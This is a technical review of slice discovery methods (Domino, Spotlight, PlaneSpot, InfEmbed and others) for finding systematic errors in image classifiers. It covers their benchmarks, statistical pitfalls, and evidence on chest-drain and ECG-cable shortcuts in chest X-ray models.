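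A trained model can also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding those, so the researchers made a second set of settings that used simulated predictions instead of a trained model. For the X-rays, the simulated classifier was right on 40% of images in the slice and 80% of the others, for diseased and healthy images alike, and its errors were otherwise random. Simulation removes the unplanted weaknesses, but it also means the errors are unrelated to what a real network has trouble detecting.

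The main score is precision at 10, the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a discovered slice that belong to the known error slice. *CB-SLICE*, which still used both Domino and Spotlight for comparison in 2026, gives the rule for methods that return several slices: take the best-matching discovered slice for each known one, and average these scores. Because the other slices do not count, a method that returns ten slices, nine of them meaningless, can get a perfect score. Precision at 10 therefore does not measure false discoveries or whether a person could name the slices.

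A group can also get a perfect score while containing only one of the two kinds of error a shortcut causes. The *Domino* paper defines a correlation slice as every image in which the attribute and the label disagree. For drains, that would combine collapsed lungs with no drain and treated patients whose lungs have re-expanded. A group of ten false alarms would score 1 even if it included no missed collapses.

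### Results overall and on chest X-rays

Across all 1,235 settings, Domino found 36% of the planted slices, and no earlier method found more than 23%. A planted slice counted as found if one of the discovered slices matched it with a precision above a set threshold. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* notes that even the best method missed over 60% of the slices. Everyday photographs make up 80% of the settings and chest X-rays 18%, so the 36% is not an estimate of how well Domino works on X-rays.

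Wang and colleagues report separate results for medical images. They ran Domino and their own method, InfEmbed, on the trained models. InfEmbed estimates how much each training image affects the classifier's prediction on a test image, then groups test images whose predictions depend on the training data in similar ways.

| Precision at 10, medical images | Rare | Correlation | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
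| Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The figures for rare slices are the least certain, because the benchmark has only 15 chest X-ray models with rare slices. The two methods perform almost equally on the correlation slices, which matter most for shortcuts.

*Domino* also compares embeddings on the X-rays, keeping the mixture model the same. With simulated predictions, ConVIRT's image-text embeddings scored 0.765 in average precision at 10, against 0.695 for BiT, a network trained on images alone. With trained classifiers, the classifier's own embeddings did worst on rare and mislabelled slices but about as well as the image-text embeddings on correlation slices. The researchers think the classifier's embeddings do well on correlation slices because a classifier that relies on an attribute will represent it in its embeddings. If so, text adds little to the grouping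 itself when the aim is to find a shortcut. The paper highlights an advantage of at least 9 percentage points for image-text embeddings, but on everyday photographs that advantage appeared with simulated predictions, while with trained models BiT did just as well as CLIP.

As a baseline, the researchers sorted images into the four combinations of label and prediction, without using the mixture model. On correlation slices, this did well in all three kinds of data and sometimes beat Domino. They concluded that looking at those four groups may be enough to find a shortcut when the correlation is strong.

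The drain case shows why such a crude method can do well. At the threshold in the earlier table, the NIH classifier missed 1% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 15% of those without. If 60% of the collapsed lungs had drains, 91% of the missed ones would have none; if 80% had drains, 79% would have none. Ten missed cases picked at random would therefore have an average precision at 10 of about 0.8 to 0.9, without any clustering. A high score on a correlation slice may thus depend more on how heavily the classifier relies on the shortcut than on what the discovery method adds. Someone looking at the ten X-rays would still have to notice that the drains were missing.

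Later comparisons with Spotlight mostly use photographs. The Stanford researchers released 984 models, the same number as were trained on everyday photographs. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested four methods on 886 of the public settings. Domino's precision at 10 was 0.53 on rare slices and 0.52 on mislabelled ones, against 0.29 and 0.43 for Spotlight. The scores were closer on correlation slices, at 0.36 for Domino and 0.32 for Spotlight. A new method by Yu and colleagues, which looks for high-loss images that are close neighbours in the embedding space, scored higher than both on all three slice types.

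But the ranking depends on the benchmark. In another test with planted weaknesses, using artificial pictures of simple shapes, Wang and colleagues found that Spotlight recovered 79% of the weaknesses and Domino 64%. Domino's score also varies between studies. On rare slices in photographs, Wang and colleagues report 0.40, well below the 0.53 that Yu and colleagues found. Small differences between methods therefore mean little unless the same researchers ran the methods on the same models.

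### What a planted failure can show

Success on the benchmark shows that a method can recover a subgroup without being given its labels. But the labels must exist, because researchers need them to plant the weakness and score the result. The MIMIC-CXR annotations cover 14 conditions. An artefact outside these annotations, such as a cable or the trace of a particular scanner, could not become a planted slice until someone labelled it. Yu and colleagues likewise object that an evaluation based on metadata can overlook failures the metadata do not capture.

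Domino's success at finding planted slices based on recorded conditions may not carry over to slices based on artefacts. Its X-ray embeddings come from training on reports, which are more likely to describe a patient's condition than the equipment that produced the image, so slices based on conditions test Domino where its embeddings should be strongest.

Yu and colleagues also tried four methods on a CheXpert classifier with no planted failures. The classifier, which predicted whether a patient was ill, was right on 45.5% of ill patients and 91.0% of healthy ones. Domino found a slice of ill patients with 31.5% accuracy. Its slice of healthy patients had 88.4% accuracy, which is so close to the overall figure that it is hardly an error slice. The new method found a slice of healthy patients with 63.3% accuracy, and the images sampled from it were all side views. This pattern is clear, but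 the view is commonly recorded, so researchers could have checked it directly. Yu and colleagues also did not test whether the view caused the errors.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing for an unrecorded artefact by adding one to the images. Their classifier had to sort hand X-rays into five age groups by bone development. In three separate runs, they added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the middle of puberty and left the test images unchanged. Each time, InfEmbed returned two slices with an accuracy of at most 40%, and the worst one consisted of test images from the middle of puberty. About 80% of the training images that most worsened predictions on that slice carried the added mark. Every training image in that age group had the mark, so this figure alone cannot separate the effect of the mark from that of the age group. A person looking at those images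 could see the mark, though, and Wang and colleagues leave the user to work out which feature is responsible.

None of the test images had the mark, so every one from the middle of puberty was bias-conflicting, which made this shortcut unusually easy to expose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that InfEmbed cannot find a kind of error that the test data do not contain.

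## Whether discovered groups are real and whether people can name them

When researchers plant a failure, they can compare a discovered group with the slice they planted. A user of an ordinary model has only the group's images and the model's error rate on them, and both can be misleading.

### Selection and chance

In the zebra example of Plumb and colleagues, a method returns only the misclassified pictures of zebras with people, so the model seems to fail on all such pictures. Usually a method also returns some correctly classified images, but the group's error rate can still be misleading. Suppose 200 X-rays share a feature and the model is wrong on 20 of them, the same 10% error rate as on other X-rays. A method that looks for errors might return a group with 18 of those 20 errors and only 12 of the 180 correct predictions. Every image in the group has the feature and the group's error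 rate is 60%, even though the feature has nothing to do with the errors.

The problem arises because the method uses the same errors to form a group and to measure its error rate. *CB-SLICE* clusters only the images that the model got wrong, so every slice has an error rate of 100%. In its tests on bird pictures, the model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water, one of the two known error slices, but that figure can't be calculated from a slice that contains only mistakes.

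Chance can produce a bad group even when the method ignores the errors. Take 1,500 images with an overall error rate of 10% and split them at random into 15 groups of 100. The error rate of a group then has a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. Among 15 draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average. The worst group will therefore typically have an error rate about 10 points above the best, roughly 15% against 5%. A method that ranks the worst group first would put this accident at the top of its list. Smaller groups increase the risk: with 30 groups of 50, the expected gap is about 17 points.

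### Measuring the groups on new images

The usual protection against chance is to form the groups on one set of images and measure their error rates on another. A group that reached 15% by luck should fall back to about 10% on new images, while a real weakness should persist. The rule for assigning new images to groups, such as choosing the nearest cloud in the embedding space, must not depend on whether the model misclassifies them. Domino's original rule uses both the true label and the prediction, so it would tend to put newly misclassified images into the error slice again, and the selection effect would remain on new data.

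Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, removed the true label from Domino's mixture model and studied a chest X-ray classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They fitted 15 groups on 22,263 validation images and assigned 22,281 test images to those groups. They compared each group with all the images outside it, using a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value needed for significance as the number of comparisons grows, from 0.05 for one comparison to about 0.003 for 15.

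Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 groups and ranged from 61% to 92%. Random groups of equal size would produce a range of only about 3 points, so chance cannot explain the differences. Selection may still explain some of them, because the grouping uses the model's predictions. In the worst group, the model classified nearly every heart as enlarged. Its sensitivity (the share of diseased images it classified correctly) was 98%, and its specificity (the share of healthy images it classified correctly) was 2%. Grouping any classifier's positive predictions together would give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The group's accuracy of 61% is the share of its images that do show an enlarged heart.

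Such a group may still be a useful warning that the model's positive results are often wrong. But it needn't correspond to a kind of patient or image, and Bissoto and colleagues found no recorded attribute that accounted for it.

### SpotCheck and PlaneSpot

Testing a group on new images helps show whether it is real, but not how many weaknesses the method missed. The Domino benchmark does not fully show this either, because its trained models can have weaknesses that nobody planted. Plumb and colleagues built the SpotCheck benchmark from artificial images so simple that they knew every feature that could vary.

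Each picture has a background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles or text in different sizes, colours and textures. A network has to decide whether a square is present. A weakness is a combination of features, such as a square with a circle. The researchers planted each weakness by giving the wrong label to every training picture with that combination, but kept the test labels correct. The trained networks were right on about 99% of the pictures outside the planted weaknesses and on almost none inside them, so few errors could have come from other weaknesses.

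The researchers made 100 such networks with one to three weaknesses each. They gave each discovery method the test pictures that contained a square and let it return up to 10 groups. A group belongs to a weakness if at least 80% of its pictures come from that weakness. The method has discovered the weakness if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the weakness's pictures. The two scores are then

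discovery rate = weaknesses discovered / all weaknesses,

false discovery rate = groups that belong to no weakness / groups returned.

Suppose a network has one weakness, made up of 100 pictures, and a method returns three groups. Group A has 50 pictures, 45 of them from the weakness; group B has 60, with 15 from the weakness; and group C has 40, with 36 from the weakness. Groups A and C belong to the weakness and together contain 81 of its pictures, so the discovery rate is 1. Group B does not belong to the weakness, so the false discovery rate is one third. Group B would not affect precision at 10.

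Plumb and colleagues compared Domino and Spotlight with Barlow and their own method, PlaneSpot. Barlow uses a decision tree to divide the images by features from a separate network. PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's embedding to two numbers and adds the classifier's confidence as a third before clustering. The Domino researchers had found that one number about the model's errors can easily have too little influence on the clusters when it is combined with a long embedding. This is less likely when there are only two other numbers.

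| | Discovery rate, artificial pictures | False discovery rate, artificial pictures | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The low false discovery rates exclude the networks on which a method discovered nothing. This matters most for Barlow, which missed more than half of the weaknesses. The researchers also counted only as many top-ranked groups as the discovery rate required, so a user who looked at all 10 groups could find more false ones.

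The last column comes from a similar test on photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The researchers planted weaknesses such as "elephants with people" in networks that detect animals, and kept the 65 networks that had learned every intended weakness. Every method discovered far fewer weaknesses, even though the researchers lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%. They could not compute a false discovery rate, because a network trained on real photographs probably also has weaknesses they did not plant. They warn against treating SpotCheck's scores as estimates of performance on realistic images.

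Wang and colleagues later ran InfEmbed on a version of SpotCheck with fewer features. InfEmbed had a discovery rate of 0.91 and a false discovery rate of 0.15, compared with 0.85 and 0.07 for PlaneSpot. By these figures, InfEmbed finds slightly more weaknesses, but about twice the share of the groups it returns are false, and each takes someone time to examine.

### Several weaknesses at once

All four methods that Plumb and colleagues tested had lower discovery rates and higher false discovery rates when a network had two or three weaknesses than when it had one. Discovery rates also fell on the photographs. In the artificial pictures, a common cause was that a method merged several weaknesses into one group. If two weaknesses contribute equally to a group, only 50% of its images come from each, so the group counts as a false discovery and neither weakness counts as found. A person looking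 at the group might find no theme, even though every image in it came from a real weakness.

Each model in the Domino benchmark has only one planted weakness, so the benchmark's results may be too optimistic for classifiers with several. A chest X-ray classifier could easily rely on chest drains in one group of patients and do badly on low-quality bedside images of another.

Every method except Spotlight was worse at finding weaknesses that needed more features to define, which were also rarer. All of them had particular trouble when the weakness depended on whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own embedding, were less sensitive to the type of feature than Domino and Barlow. This favours using the classifier's embedding to find shortcuts, which agrees with the Domino results on correlation slices.

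Asking for more groups makes merging less likely but also produces smaller groups, whose error rates vary more by chance. The best setting can also depend on the weakness. With two different minimum region sizes, Spotlight had nearly identical average results on SpotCheck but differed clearly in which weaknesses it found. Developers who don't know the weaknesses in advance have no direct way to tune such a setting.

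*CB-SLICE* groups the mistakes of concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named features, or concepts, and then compute the label from those predictions. Mistakes with similar errors in the concepts go into the same group, or slice. To choose the number of slices without knowing the true ones, the paper proposes trying several values and looking for the point at which the method's training loss stops improving.

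On a task of adding two handwritten digits, the loss levelled off at about 5 to 10 slices, and the match with the known error slices stopped improving in the same range. Only two slices were known, so the point where the loss levels off suggests how finely to divide the errors, not how many weaknesses the model has. The evidence comes from one simple dataset, and the method needs concept labels, which don't exist for an unrecorded shortcut in X-rays.

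In one variant of InfEmbed, the user sets a minimum group size and a maximum accuracy instead of the number of groups, and the algorithm keeps splitting groups until it finds some that qualify or the groups become too small. Wang and colleagues tried this on a photograph classifier with 69% accuracy, asking for groups of at least 25 images with at most 40% accuracy, and got 25 groups. Such a rule is easier to understand than a number of groups, but repeated splitting makes it more likely that some groups qualify by chance. An image's influence embedding also depends on how far the prediction is from the label, so the method tends to group errors together. Both are reasons to measure the groups' accuracy again on new images.

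A user should also look beyond the first few images in a group, because a name that fits those images may fit hardly any of the others. In the bird test, for an ordinary network, 53% of the ten highest-ranked images in Domino's matching slices belonged to the known error slices. *CB-SLICE* reports that the share was only 5% across all the images in those slices.

### Asking people to describe the groups

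Most researchers who present a new method look at a few images from each group and describe the theme themselves, without checking whether the model does worse on other images that fit the description. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) focuses on that check.

The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs, without planting any weaknesses in it. For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they made four groups with Domino, four with PlaneSpot and four by drawing misclassified images at random. The random groups imitated a developer who simply looks through the errors. Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three participants saw each group.

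For each group, the student looked at the top 20 images, with the model's errors marked in red, and wrote a description of where the model did badly. The student then marked the images that fitted the description and rated how hard the description was to write.

To test a description, the researchers used CLIP to search for other photographs that matched it. They checked the results by eye and kept up to 40. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. For 44 of the 180 descriptions they could not find the 15 matching images they required, which left 136.

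| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors in correct descriptions was statistically significant. The three conditions ranked in the same order at every threshold the researchers tried. The test may have favoured Domino somewhat, because CLIP supplied both the embeddings for Domino's groups and the search for matching photographs. Looking at random errors was still of some use, since a third of the descriptions based on them were correct.

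Students found the Domino and PlaneSpot groups easier to describe than the random ones. But descriptions that fitted more of a group's images were no more likely to be correct. For Domino and PlaneSpot groups, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suspect the selection effect is the reason. A group may contain the model's errors on a certain kind of image but leave out most of its correct predictions, so the group looks coherent even if the model does well on that kind of image overall.

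The three students also often disagreed. They wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza, and three different descriptions for 30%. Different descriptions can each be correct, so disagreement does not prove that a group is meaningless, but it does mean that one person's description is a hypothesis to test.

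Testing a description is hard because the result depends on how one finds the matching images. In a small trial with five descriptions, Johnson and colleagues compared two ways of searching with CLIP. On the photographs that actually matched, the model's accuracy was 30% with one search and 47% with the other. Their overall conclusions held with both.

A group can also have a common cause that isn't visible in its images, so someone who sees only those images might dismiss the group as noise. One of InfEmbed's slices consisted mainly of vine snakes and analogue clocks. Wang and colleagues looked at the training images that had most worsened the network's predictions on the slice and found clock hands in all of them. They concluded that the network was confusing clock hands with snakes.

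### What carries over to medical classifiers

The statistical problems of selection and chance apply to any kind of image, and they are often worse in medical test sets, which contain few cases of a disease. Scores from artificial pictures and photographs apply less well to medical images. In SpotCheck, a network fails on almost every picture that falls within one of its weaknesses, whereas a classifier that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs still finds most of the cases that have no drain.

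The threshold for a correct description would also need to change. At the setting in the earlier table, the NIH classifier found 94% of all collapsed lungs and 85% of those without a drain. "Collapsed lungs without a drain" would be an incorrect description by the students' standard, which requires a gap of 20 points. But a collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated, so a gap of 9 points may be large enough to matter.

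In *SEG4SEG*, Weng, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested slice discovery on medical segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a lesion instead of giving a diagnosis. They categorized the possible sources of systematic error and adapted existing methods to look for them without manual annotations. They tested these methods against explicit success criteria on four controlled types of failure and two real ones, and concluded that the methods can identify systematic errors. Including real failures made the test more demanding than using controlled ones alone. The results do not carry over directly to classifiers, because an outline can be partly wrong while a diagnosis is either right or wrong. Explicit success criteria would be just as useful for classifiers, since without them researchers can settle on a convincing theme after seeing the images.

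In medicine, naming the groups is the least tested step. Bissoto and colleagues described their chest X-ray groups by looking for recorded attributes that were unusually common in them. They could partly describe many groups, for example as side views or patients with support devices, but some differences remained unexplained. Two groups of side views had similar attributes, yet the model's accuracy was 91% on one and 85% on the other. Another group had no strong link to any attribute. The descriptions also changed with the embedding. When the researchers replaced general-purpose CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images and texts, the performance gaps stayed similar, but the groups had stronger links to other diseases. Researchers cannot use recorded attributes to name a shortcut that nobody recorded, and Bissoto and colleagues leave the unexplained groups for experts to examine.

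Johnson and colleagues did not test clinicians, and note that people who know the data well may interpret the groups differently. A radiologist would recognise a drain or a subtle collapse that a computer science student would miss, but might also see a familiar disease in a group whose images actually share a trace left by the scanner. To test this, researchers could show radiologists discovered groups and random samples of errors with the same label, without saying which is which, and ask them to describe each set. They could then measure the model on new X-rays that fit each description. The random samples would be essential because a radiologist found the chest drains by reading through ungrouped errors.

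## ECG cables and the performance gap between men and women

The large public chest X-ray collections record each patient's sex, so researchers can easily compare a classifier's performance on men and women, but explaining a difference is harder. Larrazabal and colleagues reported in 2020 that classifiers did better on whichever sex made up more of the training data. But gaps remained even with equal numbers of men and women, favouring men for some diseases and women for others. In 2023, Weng and colleagues investigated whether anatomy was responsible and ruled out breast shadows, but the gap remained unexplained.

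In 2024, Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery to look for the cause of the gap. They concluded that chest drains explained most of it in classifiers of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air collected outside it. They also reported that ECG cables, which run from electrodes on the patient's chest to a heart monitor, were a shortcut in classifiers of atelectasis, where part of the lung loses its air. They considered this shortcut previously unknown.

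### A layer trained to keep what matters for the diagnosis

Olesen and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on NIH-CXR14 and on CheXpert. They kept one X-ray per patient, with equal numbers of men and women, and preferred X-rays that showed a collapsed lung. They set aside the X-rays with drain labels and divided the rest at random into 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. They repeated this division ten times.

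For their discovery method, they added a layer between the network's penultimate layer, which outputs 2,048 numbers per image, and the final step. The added layer outputs 128 numbers between 0 and 1. They trained only this layer, using the same procedure as for the classifier.

Unlike the principal component analysis in Domino, this training makes the layer keep information that helps to predict the label. Adding the layer hardly changed the classifier's accuracy or AUROC, so it discarded little that the classifier needed. The layer should also keep shortcuts, because they help to predict the label just as signs of the disease do. It might discard features that make an X-ray harder to read without pointing to either label.

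A Gaussian mixture model then clusters the images by their 128 numbers, separately for images with and without the disease. The researchers also used the gap statistic to check that the data contained clusters. It compares how tightly the points group with how tightly structureless data would.

### Ranking the clusters by Brier score

For n images with scores pᵢ and labels yᵢ (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy), the Brier score averages the squared differences between the two:

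Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The average squared difference between a model's scores and the correct labels is 0 for a perfect model and 0.25 for a model that always answers 0.5. Suppose a cluster contains three diseased images, each labelled 1, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.64, and their average is 0.27.

With a threshold of 0.5, the model's accuracy on these images is two thirds. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers accuracy to one third, although the model has not changed. If the third score were 0.45 instead of 0.2, accuracy at 0.5 would still be two thirds, but the Brier score would improve to 0.16. AUROC needs no threshold, but it can't be used to rank clusters that contain only one label.

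Olesen and colleagues also chose the Brier score because it reflects both how well the model separates diseased from healthy images and how well its scores match the true frequencies. If they match, about 80% of the images with a score of 0.8 are diseased. Their other reason was that the Brier score allows fair comparisons between clusters of different sizes, which many measures of calibration do not.

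To allow for chance, the researchers used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing images from each cluster at random, with replacement, and recalculating the Brier score. The worst cluster is the one with the highest 2.5th percentile, and the best is the one with the lowest 97.5th percentile. For example, if one cluster has a Brier score of 0.40 with limits of 0.20 and 0.60, and another has 0.35 with limits of 0.32 and 0.38, the second ranks as worse because its lower limit is higher. This keeps a cluster from ranking worst just because it contains a few images that happened to have large errors.

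Each cluster contains only one label. Among diseased images, the squared difference is (1 − p)², so the worst cluster is roughly the one with the lowest scores. Among healthy images it is p², so the worst cluster is roughly the one with the highest scores. Comparing the best and worst clusters is therefore close to comparing high-scoring and low-scoring images with the same label. Olesen and colleagues did not report whether sorting the images by score would have shown the same patterns, as the crude baseline in *Domino* might suggest.

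### Drains as an explanation of the gap

For collapsed lung, the researchers looked at which other diseases and how many drains appeared in the best and worst slices. They write that the worst slices without a collapse had fewer drains than average, and the worst slices with a collapse had more. A model that relied on drains would produce the opposite pattern. They did find that opposite pattern when they grouped the images by drain label, with worse Brier scores for patients with a drain but no collapse and for patients with a collapse but no drain. Their statement about the slices also covers both collections, although the NIH images without a collapse had no drain labels. The statement is probably a slip, and the comparison by drain label is the better evidence.

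The model's scores are consistent with this. In both collections and for both sexes, the model gave collapse a higher score when a drain was present. In CheXpert, this held even for patients without a collapse. However, these comparisons are between different patients, who may differ in more than the drain.

A shortcut that works equally well for men and women would not produce a gap between them. The drain labels, however, showed some differences.

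| Share of images with a drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH-CXR14, collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

The simple drain rule from the start of this reference shows how such differences become a performance gap. If a share p of the diseased images and a share q of the healthy ones have drains, the rule's AUROC, counting ties as half, is

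AUROC = ½(1 + p − q).

For CheXpert this gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, so the rule does 4 points better on women. Among patients without a collapse, drains are more common in men, which leads to more false alarms. In NIH-CXR14, the higher share of drains among men with a collapse would favour men by about 3 points if drains were equally common in the healthy images of both sexes. If healthy men there had the same excess of drains as in CheXpert, this advantage would disappear. A real network also uses evidence from the lung, so the effect of the drains on its AUROC should usually be smaller.

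Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation on CheXpert, where they had drain labels for both kinds of image. The AUROCs for men and women differed significantly on a test set with the natural distribution of drains (p below 0.001), but not on one where drains were equally common in both sexes (p above 0.1). The researchers conclude that reliance on drains causes a large part of the gap.

The result supports the explanation, but less firmly than the p-values suggest. The researchers plotted results from ten random divisions of the data and used a Mann-Whitney U-test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. If the values were the ten AUROCs for each sex, the test shows that the gap persists when the model is retrained, but not that it would persist with other patients. Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, so the balanced test set had at most 972 images.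 Even with all 972, split evenly by sex and diagnosis, and an AUROC of about 0.8, the gap between the sexes would have a standard error of nearly 3 points, which is not much smaller than the gap the drain rule itself would produce. A p-value above 0.1 also does not show that the remaining gap is zero.

Balancing the drains may also have balanced other things, because patients with a drain have had treatment and may be sicker or have other diseases. The researchers noticed that the best and worst slices also differed in the other diseases they contained. They did not investigate further because they thought the balanced test showed that drains explained most of the gap.

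Later work suggests that the gap depends on the model and the data. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each pairing of nine public image networks with 13 findings, including pneumothorax and atelectasis. AUROC differed significantly between the sexes in only one of five collections. So in at least one of the two collections that Olesen and colleagues used, none of these classifiers showed a significant gap. Lotfinia and colleagues tested significance by resampling patients, which does account for the choice of patients. But they fitted simple classifiers to fixed embeddings instead of training whole networks, so their result does not directly contradict the earlier one.

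Their work also shows that equal AUROCs don't guarantee equal false alarm rates. They found no significant difference in AUROC between racial groups within either of the two hospitals that recorded race, yet in one hospital 107 of the 117 classifiers had significantly different false alarm rates at the shared threshold. A shortcut could produce the same pattern between men and women. If drains were more common in men by the same margin with and without a collapse, p and q would rise by the same amount, so the drain rule would have the same AUROC for both sexes but a higher false alarm rate for men.

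### Cables in the best and worst slices for atelectasis

The researchers knew to look for drains and already had labels for them, but for atelectasis they didn't know what shortcut to look for and had no labels for one. They looked through the best and worst slices and noticed that ECG cables seemed much more common in some than in others. They then picked 100 images at random from each of the four slices and recorded whether cables were visible.

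| Share of images with ECG cables | Worst slice | Best slice |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| No atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

Among patients with atelectasis, cables were more common in the images the model handled well, but among patients without it, they were more common in the images the model handled badly. This reversal would be expected if the model used cables as a shortcut for detecting atelectasis. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.6 to lungs with atelectasis and 0.2 to lungs without, and adds 0.3 whenever it detects a cable. In patients with atelectasis, whose label is 1, the cable raises the score to 0.9 and lowers the squared difference between score and label from 0.16 to 0.01. In patients without it, whose label is 0, the cable raises the score to 0.5 and increases the squared difference from 0.04 to 0.25.

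The reversal rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that cables make the images harder to read by lying across the lungs. If that were the cause, the worst slice for each label would contain more cables. Clustering the two labels separately was useful because a mixed slice could hide the opposite patterns by combining them.

Chance cannot explain differences this large, since with 100 images a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The people who labelled the cables were not radiologists, and Olesen and colleagues do not say whether the labellers knew which slice each image came from. But ECG cables are usually easy to see on an X-ray, and mistakes or the labellers' expectations are unlikely to have turned a small difference into one of 85 points.

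However, half of the images in the worst atelectasis slice had cables, and the model still gave them low scores. A model that looked only for cables would not have missed them. Olesen and colleagues do not report what share of all patients with atelectasis had cables, so we cannot tell whether 50% is unusually low. They also do not report the share for patients without atelectasis. Both shares are needed because cables can work as a shortcut only if they are more common in patients with atelectasis in the training data. Labelling a random sample of each group would settle whether they are.

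The evidence linking cables to the gap between men and women is weaker still. In the abstract, the researchers attribute that gap to differences between the sexes in how common both shortcuts are. But they give no figures for cables by sex, and no test in which cables are equally common in men and women. In the body of the paper, they write only that cables may explain the gap for atelectasis.

### Cables or sicker patients

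The slices show that, among patients with the same label, the model's scores tend to be higher when cables are visible. That would also happen if the model did not use the cables but relied on something that often occurs with them. Patients on a heart monitor are often ill enough to be X-rayed in bed. They may breathe shallowly, which makes their lungs look smaller and denser, and they may have other tubes or fluid around the lungs. If any of these raised the model's score, cables would be common in the high-scoring slices for both labels, as they are in the table.

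Some of these features are shortcuts too. If the model reacted to the look of a bedside X-ray, the finding would still matter, but removing the cables would not help. Other features, such as poorly expanded lungs, can be close to the disease itself. The reversal cannot distinguish these features from shortcuts, because a healthy lung that resembles a diseased one would also get a high score.

If the model relies on cables, its AUROC should fall in an intensive care unit, where most patients are monitored and a cable is weak evidence of atelectasis. In wards where few patients are monitored, the model would be more likely to miss the disease. The overall result on a mixed test set would overstate its performance in both places.

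### Earlier reports of cables

*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) had already given an ECG lead as an example of a feature that a network could easily learn but that might not predict the disease at another hospital. The paper did not test this example.

Two years later, in *POTHER*, Szczepański, Sitek and colleagues (2022) listed ECG leads among the main misleading features in COVIDx, a collection used to train COVID-19 classifiers. They relied on activation maps, which highlight the regions that contribute most to a prediction. These maps are coarse, and cables often lie over the lung, so a highlighted region can contain both. Their own classifier makes a prediction for each of many small patches and takes the majority vote. In one example, the predictions for 3 of 9 patches changed near a cable, but the majority vote stayed the same.

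*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (Han, Žigutytė and colleagues, 2023) looks more directly at what a model uses. The researchers' system represents an X-ray as 512 numbers, computes the probability of each finding from those numbers, and can turn them back into an image. The researchers took X-rays without a given finding, shifted the numbers to raise its probability, and generated new images. A radiologist then noted what else had appeared. ECG cables appeared for 10 of the 11 findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The exception was collapsed lung, for which the radiologist noted drains and the wires that hold the breastbone together after surgery.

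This is more informative than a count of cables in real X-rays, because the direction of the shift comes from the classifier. But if the system represents cables and severe illness in similar ways, a shift towards illness could produce cables as a side effect. Three radiologists later identified such features in many real X-rays with the same findings, including those of 24 of 30 patients with heart failure. The features were therefore present in the data, but this doesn't show that the classifier relied on them.

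Atelectasis was not among the 11 findings, so the specific link that Olesen and colleagues reported appears to be new, although the broader idea that a chest X-ray classifier might rely on ECG cables is older.

### Tests that could settle it

The most direct test is to compare the model's atelectasis scores on two versions of the same X-ray that differ only in whether the cables are present. If the score is lower without the cables, the model uses them. Olesen and colleagues did not edit any images, and no later study appears to have repeated their cable counts or run this test on an atelectasis classifier.

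Recent work shows that such editing is feasible. Li, Girten and colleagues (2026), in *PCXR-Copilot*, marked medical devices by hand in 1,000 chest X-rays of children in cardiac intensive care, 536 of which showed ECG leads. They trained one network to outline the devices and another to fill in the outlined areas with plausible tissue. They calculated an index of fluid in the lungs with and without this editing, keeping everything else the same. With the editing, the correlation between the index and the share of the lung covered by devices fell from 0.13 to 0.05.

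Thin cables are difficult for this method. The outlines matched hand-drawn ones only moderately well, with an overlap score of 78% (100% is perfect). About a third of the contrast between devices and surrounding tissue remained after the filling-in, and the researchers saw traces where the outlines had missed parts of thin structures. A network might still detect a faint line that a person would overlook.

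An unchanged score would therefore be hard to interpret. *PRISM* (2025) describes a system that alters X-rays according to a written instruction, such as removing medical devices. A classifier trained on ordinary X-rays still reported devices in the altered images. The paper attributes this to the training data, where devices often accompany fluid around the lungs, so the fluid alone may have been enough for the classifier to report a device. Traces of the removed devices could have had the same effect.

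A fall in the score would be more convincing, provided the editing itself did not cause it. Researchers could check this by filling in strips of the same size and shape where there is no cable. They could also add cables to X-rays that have none and see whether the score rises. The cleanest test would compare two unedited X-rays of the same patient from the same day, one with the cables moved aside, since the lungs should be nearly the same in both.

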